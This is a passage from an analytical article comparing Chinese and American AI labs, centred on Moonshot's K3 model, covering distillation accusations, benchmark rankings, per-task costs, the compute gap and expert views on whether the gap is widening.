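吕 repeated reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights too early. 吴 lists OpenAI among the signatories, which is in tension with the lobbying reports, though a company can support open weights in general and still want limits on Chinese ones. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose restrictions, since it sells chips to whoever runs a model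 and gains when models are cheap and plentiful.

Anthropic had made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, when it said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 could be useful, since it had used only about 800,000 samples in a late stage of R1's training. According to *杨植麟和Kimi，拿了DeepSeek的旧剧本*, a second-hand account published by TMTPost (钛媒体), Anthropic's chief executive told a congressional hearing in July that K3 had also distilled Anthropic's model.

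The signatories of the July letter defended distillation in general as a normal way to build on earlier work, and argued that outlawing it would choke innovation. They are right about the technique, which American labs routinely use on their own models. But Anthropic complained about fake accounts and broken terms of use, which the signatories' defence doesn't address. Even if true, the complaint wouldn't fully explain K3. Moonshot could have used Claude's answers to teach a model to write better code, but not to learn how to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on limited hardware.

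### How far behind China is

K3 gives the best snapshot of the gap in test scores. It scored 57 at its release on the general index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it fell to fourth five days later. 许 notes that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not Fable 5, on a test of realistic office work, and that it took first place in a contest for building web pages. That contest is based on how much users like the look and feel of a page, so it covers only a small part of programming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since July, so K3's ranking then does not show where it stands in December.

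Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months.

The Chinese labs' models vary widely in cost. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, against about $0.04 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, partly because K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as V3 did. Xu concluded that Moonshot had joined the frontier without matching the combination of strong performance and very low price that made DeepSeek so disruptive. American prices were also falling. On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in ability at half the price.

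The gap in computing power is much wider. 吕 reported that Morgan Stanley expected the five largest American technology companies to make capital investments of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used to train K3. 腾讯科技 guessed that Moonshot had several thousand chips of the H100's generation, but no large installation of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell chips so tightly that they work almost as one.

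Moonshot's engineers made up for some of this in software. Training produces huge numbers of intermediate results that the chips need again later to work out how to adjust each parameter. A program decides whether to keep each result on the chip, move it to the server's ordinary memory, compress it to 8 bits, or discard it and recompute it. The engineers also redesigned the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, so that long texts take less calculation. 腾讯科技 puts the total gain in training efficiency at nearly 2.5 times, which would offset only a 2.5-fold shortage of chips.

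Some of the gloomiest assessments come from people working in Chinese AI. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. He said this within days of his company's stock market debut, when he had every reason to sound confident. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Qwen, saw at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. He said American labs could devote enormous computing power to research on the next generation, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions six months later, which suggests that he had described the problem accurately.

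In April, a former ByteDance researcher made a different criticism in *前字节研究员深度访谈* (2026), an interview on the podcast 跨国串门儿计划. The researcher thought Chinese models had caught up on benchmarks but remained worse to use and less original, because labs chased leaderboard rankings and relied on distillation instead of learning to produce good training data themselves. This is only one unnamed person's opinion, but it is a reason to distrust any estimate of the gap based on test scores alone. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the American AI research newsletter Interconnects, took a middle position, predicting that open models would not keep up with closed ones in every area but would win more of the repetitive, automated work. The OpenRouter figures fit that prediction well.

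Epoch's steady lag and Tang's widening gap are compatible, because the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months. A lab seven months behind can then handle tasks half as long as the leader's. If the length instead doubles every four months, the same lag leaves the lab handling tasks less than a third as long.
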